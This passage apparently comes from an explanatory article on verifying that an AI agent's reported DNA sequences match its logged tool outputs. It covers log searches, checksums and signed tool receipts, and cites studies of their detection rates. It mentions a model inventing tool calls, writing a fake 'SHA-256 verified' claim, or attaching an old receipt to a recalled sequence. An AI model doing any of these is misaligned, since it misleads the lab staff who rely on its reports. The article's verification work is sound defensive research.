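3. Trace the input of that result. The letters in entry 3 match entry 2, which came from the laboratory's file and not from the model. Confirm that the file and entry name are the ones the user asked for.
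4. Rerun the operation on the letters from the file, preferably with a separate program that the agent didn't write, and compare the results.

An accidental match is extremely unlikely for a sequence of this length. A tool result of 10,000 random letters has 9,984 places where a seventeen-letter string can start, so the expected number of matches for a given string is

9,984 × 4^-17 ≈ 5.8 × 10^-7

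or about 6 in 10 million. Short strings are another matter. A given six-letter restriction site would appear more than twice on average in the same random sequence, so finding it in a log means little.

Real tool results aren't random, however. Suppose the agent retrieved the full sequence of a pUC vector earlier in the session to check its length. The vector contains the M13 primer's binding site, so the result may include ACTGGCCGTCGTTTTAC even if the agent never asked a tool for a reverse complement. If the model then gave the primer's reverse complement from memory, a search of the log would find an exact match. Step 3 reveals the problem because the matching result came from a request for the vector.

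Each step catches different failures:

| What happened | Where the check fails |
|---|---|
| The model recalled the answer and no relevant tool ran | Step 2, unless another result happens to contain the sequence |
| The model lost a T while copying the tool's output | Step 2 |
| The model typed the primer from memory with an extra T | Step 3 |
| The script swapped the letters but didn't reverse them | Step 4 |
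| The laboratory's file contains the wrong primer | Nowhere |

Rerunning the operation can confirm that the answer is correct, but it is not enough to show where the answer came from. The colleague could have rerun it without the log, or quickly checked the answer by hand, since taking the reverse complement twice gives back the original sequence.

A search for an exact match can also reject a legitimate answer. If the agent joins two tool results end to end, neither result contains the whole sequence. The checker would have to match each part separately and confirm where they meet, or require a script to do the joining. Conversely, the search can accept a sequence that the model shortened itself, because any continuous piece of a 717-letter gene will pass step 2, including one that starts a letter too late.

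The log has to come from the harness and cover the whole session, including results that compaction removed from the model's context and any tool calls by a second agent. If the log omits those calls, step 2 could match the second agent's own reply.

University of Maryland's *Tool usage* demonstrates LLM, a command-line program that can keep such logs. The program can display each tool call as it happens, ask the user to approve it and show the stored calls afterwards. When approving a call, the user may notice a misremembered input before the tool runs, though few people would spot one extra T in a long string.

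No study appears to have measured how well this check works for DNA. The closest comparison is the program described earlier, which Bhaskar Gurram used in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* to check answers against tool outputs. As one test, he reran 10,396 successful calls from the logs. The results were all the same except for dates that depended on when the forecast was made.

That perfect score was possible because the simulated tools always return the same output for the same input. A reverse-complement program does too, but a search of a sequence database may return different results as the database grows, so the log should record the database version or save the complete result.

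Gurram's work also shows that a checker needs a reliable reference. His test set came with a stored list of correct tool calls for each task, but the list contradicted the question in 360 of the 945 tasks that his program could verify. So he had to work out the correct calls from the questions. A laboratory would make a similar mistake if it compared the agent's input with an old primer file.

Simpler warning rules were much less effective than comparing the letters. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld answers when a run looked suspicious. It took about 7 microseconds per run and reduced the number of wrong answers, but mainly because it withheld so many answers. Withholding the same number at random worked just as well.

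### File references and checksums

The check is easier if the model never has to write the sequence, which also avoids the typing and copying errors described earlier. A tool can save its output to a file and return a short reference, such as "result-42", along with the sequence's length. The model puts the reference in its next tool call or answer, and the harness replaces it with the stored sequence.

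The model can still choose the wrong reference. If result-41 contains a discarded primer and result-42 the approved one, getting one digit wrong selects the discarded primer. A harness can reject a reference that doesn't exist, but result-41 does exist, so the harness will insert it. Names that include the plasmid and the version make such a mistake easier to notice. A later script might also overwrite the file, so that the right reference leads to a changed sequence.

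Checksums detect that kind of change. A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data, and the same data always gives the same code. A toy version for DNA could assign A = 1, C = 2, G = 3 and T = 4, multiply each value by the letter's position, add up the products and keep the remainder after division by 97:

| Sequence | Sum | Checksum |
|---|---|---|
| ACTGGCCGTCGTTTTAC | 449 | 61 |
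| ACTGGACGTCGTTTTAC (one letter changed) | 443 | 55 |
| ACTGGCCGTCGTTTAC (one T missing) | 386 | 95 |

This version has only 97 possible results, so roughly one in 97 random sequences would have the same checksum as the correct one. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2^256 (about 10^77) possible results. Two different genes will practically never share a result, and nobody knows a workable way to find two inputs that do.

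The harness can calculate one checksum when the reverse-complement tool returns its output and another for the sequence in the final report. If they differ, the text changed in between, though the checksums don't show which letter is wrong. Harmless changes, such as lower-case letters or an extra line break, also alter a SHA-256 checksum, so the harness should first convert every sequence to the same format.

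A program has to calculate the checksum. If a model writes "SHA-256 verified" followed by 64 plausible characters without running one, it has only added another claim to check. A checksum also doesn't show where a sequence came from. If the model recalls the EGFP sequence from memory and saves it as P-117, the file's checksum will still match every time.

The log can use the same technique. Simon Willison, who develops the LLM program, describes its newer logs as content-addressable, which generally means that the software identifies each stored item by a code calculated from its contents. If someone alters a tool result in such a log, the result no longer matches its identifier. Someone who can edit the whole log could also replace the identifier, unless a copy exists elsewhere or a signature protects it.

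### Signed tool receipts

A signed receipt ties the tool, its input and its output together. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS that creates one for every tool call. For the M13 primer, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The harness runs the reverse-complement tool on GTAAAACGACGGCCAGT.
2. It calculates one SHA-256 code for the input and another for the output, and stores them in a receipt with the tool's name, the time and an identifier.
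3. It signs these details with a secret key, using a method called HMAC. Anyone with the key can confirm the signature, but nobody without it can produce a valid one.
4. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but never the key.
5. The model writes its answer and names the receipt that supports each claim.
6. A program looks up the receipt, checks the signature and compares the claim with facts that the harness extracted from the output.

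If the model invents a tool call, it has no valid receipt to cite. If it cites a real receipt but changes a letter of the sequence, the signature is still valid, and only the comparison in step 6 can reveal the change. For that comparison to work on DNA, the harness would have to store the complete sequence or its checksum. If it stored only the length, a primer with one wrong base would pass.

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 agent responses in four languages, with errors inserted into 1,200 of them. NabaOS caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 89.1% of cases where the value in the answer differed from the tool's output, which is the closest category to a miscopied sequence. It wrongly flagged 4% of the correct responses. The check added less than 15 milliseconds per response.

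Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types of error appeared equally often, so the overall rate should equal the average of their individual rates, which is 87%. It is also unclear why 6% of invented calls went undetected, since they have no receipts and a lookup should catch them all.

Two thirds of the test responses contained an error, which is probably far more than in ordinary work. If only 1 answer in 100 were faulty, a check that catches 91% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 4% of good ones would give 91 correct warnings and 396 false ones in 10,000 answers. Fewer than one warning in five would be correct. Comparing DNA letters exactly should cause fewer false alarms than comparing ordinary sentences, but nobody appears to have measured this.

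A valid receipt can also be attached to the wrong answer. For example, someone could attach a receipt from yesterday's session to a sequence that the model recalled today. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by calculating one code from the exact words of the claim, their position in the answer, the supporting passage, the version of the source and the ordered log of the run. Moving the receipt to another answer changes at least one of these, so the code no longer matches.

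The researchers' system detected 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap such parts between records. When they moved claims between records, a simpler system that paired a citation with a separate log detected only 18% of the swaps. Adding a shared run number raised this to 23%, while their combined receipt reached 99%. A laboratory that stores its logs and reports separately may therefore have all the right documents but be unable to show that they belong together.

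Even an intact receipt doesn't establish that the source supports the claim. Hu and colleagues stress this distinction and test support separately. Their simplest rule accepts a claim if at least half of its distinct words also appear in the source passage. It accepted all 16 claims that the researchers had designed to mislead it. DNA would defeat this rule easily. Suppose the source and the answer contain these sentences:

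| | |
|---|---|
| **Source** | The reverse complement of the primer is ACTGGCCGTCGTTTTAC |
| **Answer** | The reverse complement of the primer is ACTGGCCGTCGTTTAC |

The answer is missing a T, but six of its seven distinct words appear in the source, so the rule would accept it. A stricter rule, which also checked for conflicts between the claim and the source, still accepted about 7% of unsupported claims in a larger test. For a sequence, the support check should compare the letters exactly, then confirm that the plasmid and operation match those in the question.

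These checks are fast. In tests by Hu and colleagues, verifying a receipt during a run took about half a millisecond and rechecking the stored records took 1.3 milliseconds, while rerunning the agent's work took almost 17 seconds. Recomputing a reverse complement takes far less than 17 seconds, but repeating a large database search for every sequence in a report might not be practical.

Both receipt systems rely on the software that creates the record. If the harness saves the wrong output, or someone obtains the signing key, a false record will carry a valid signature. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving a request should sign the receipt instead. For P-117, the laboratory's database would sign a receipt for the request and the entry it returned, so an error or a dishonest change in the agent's software couldn't create a signed receipt. The database would still sign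 an incorrect entry, and its signature couldn't show what the model did with the letters afterwards.
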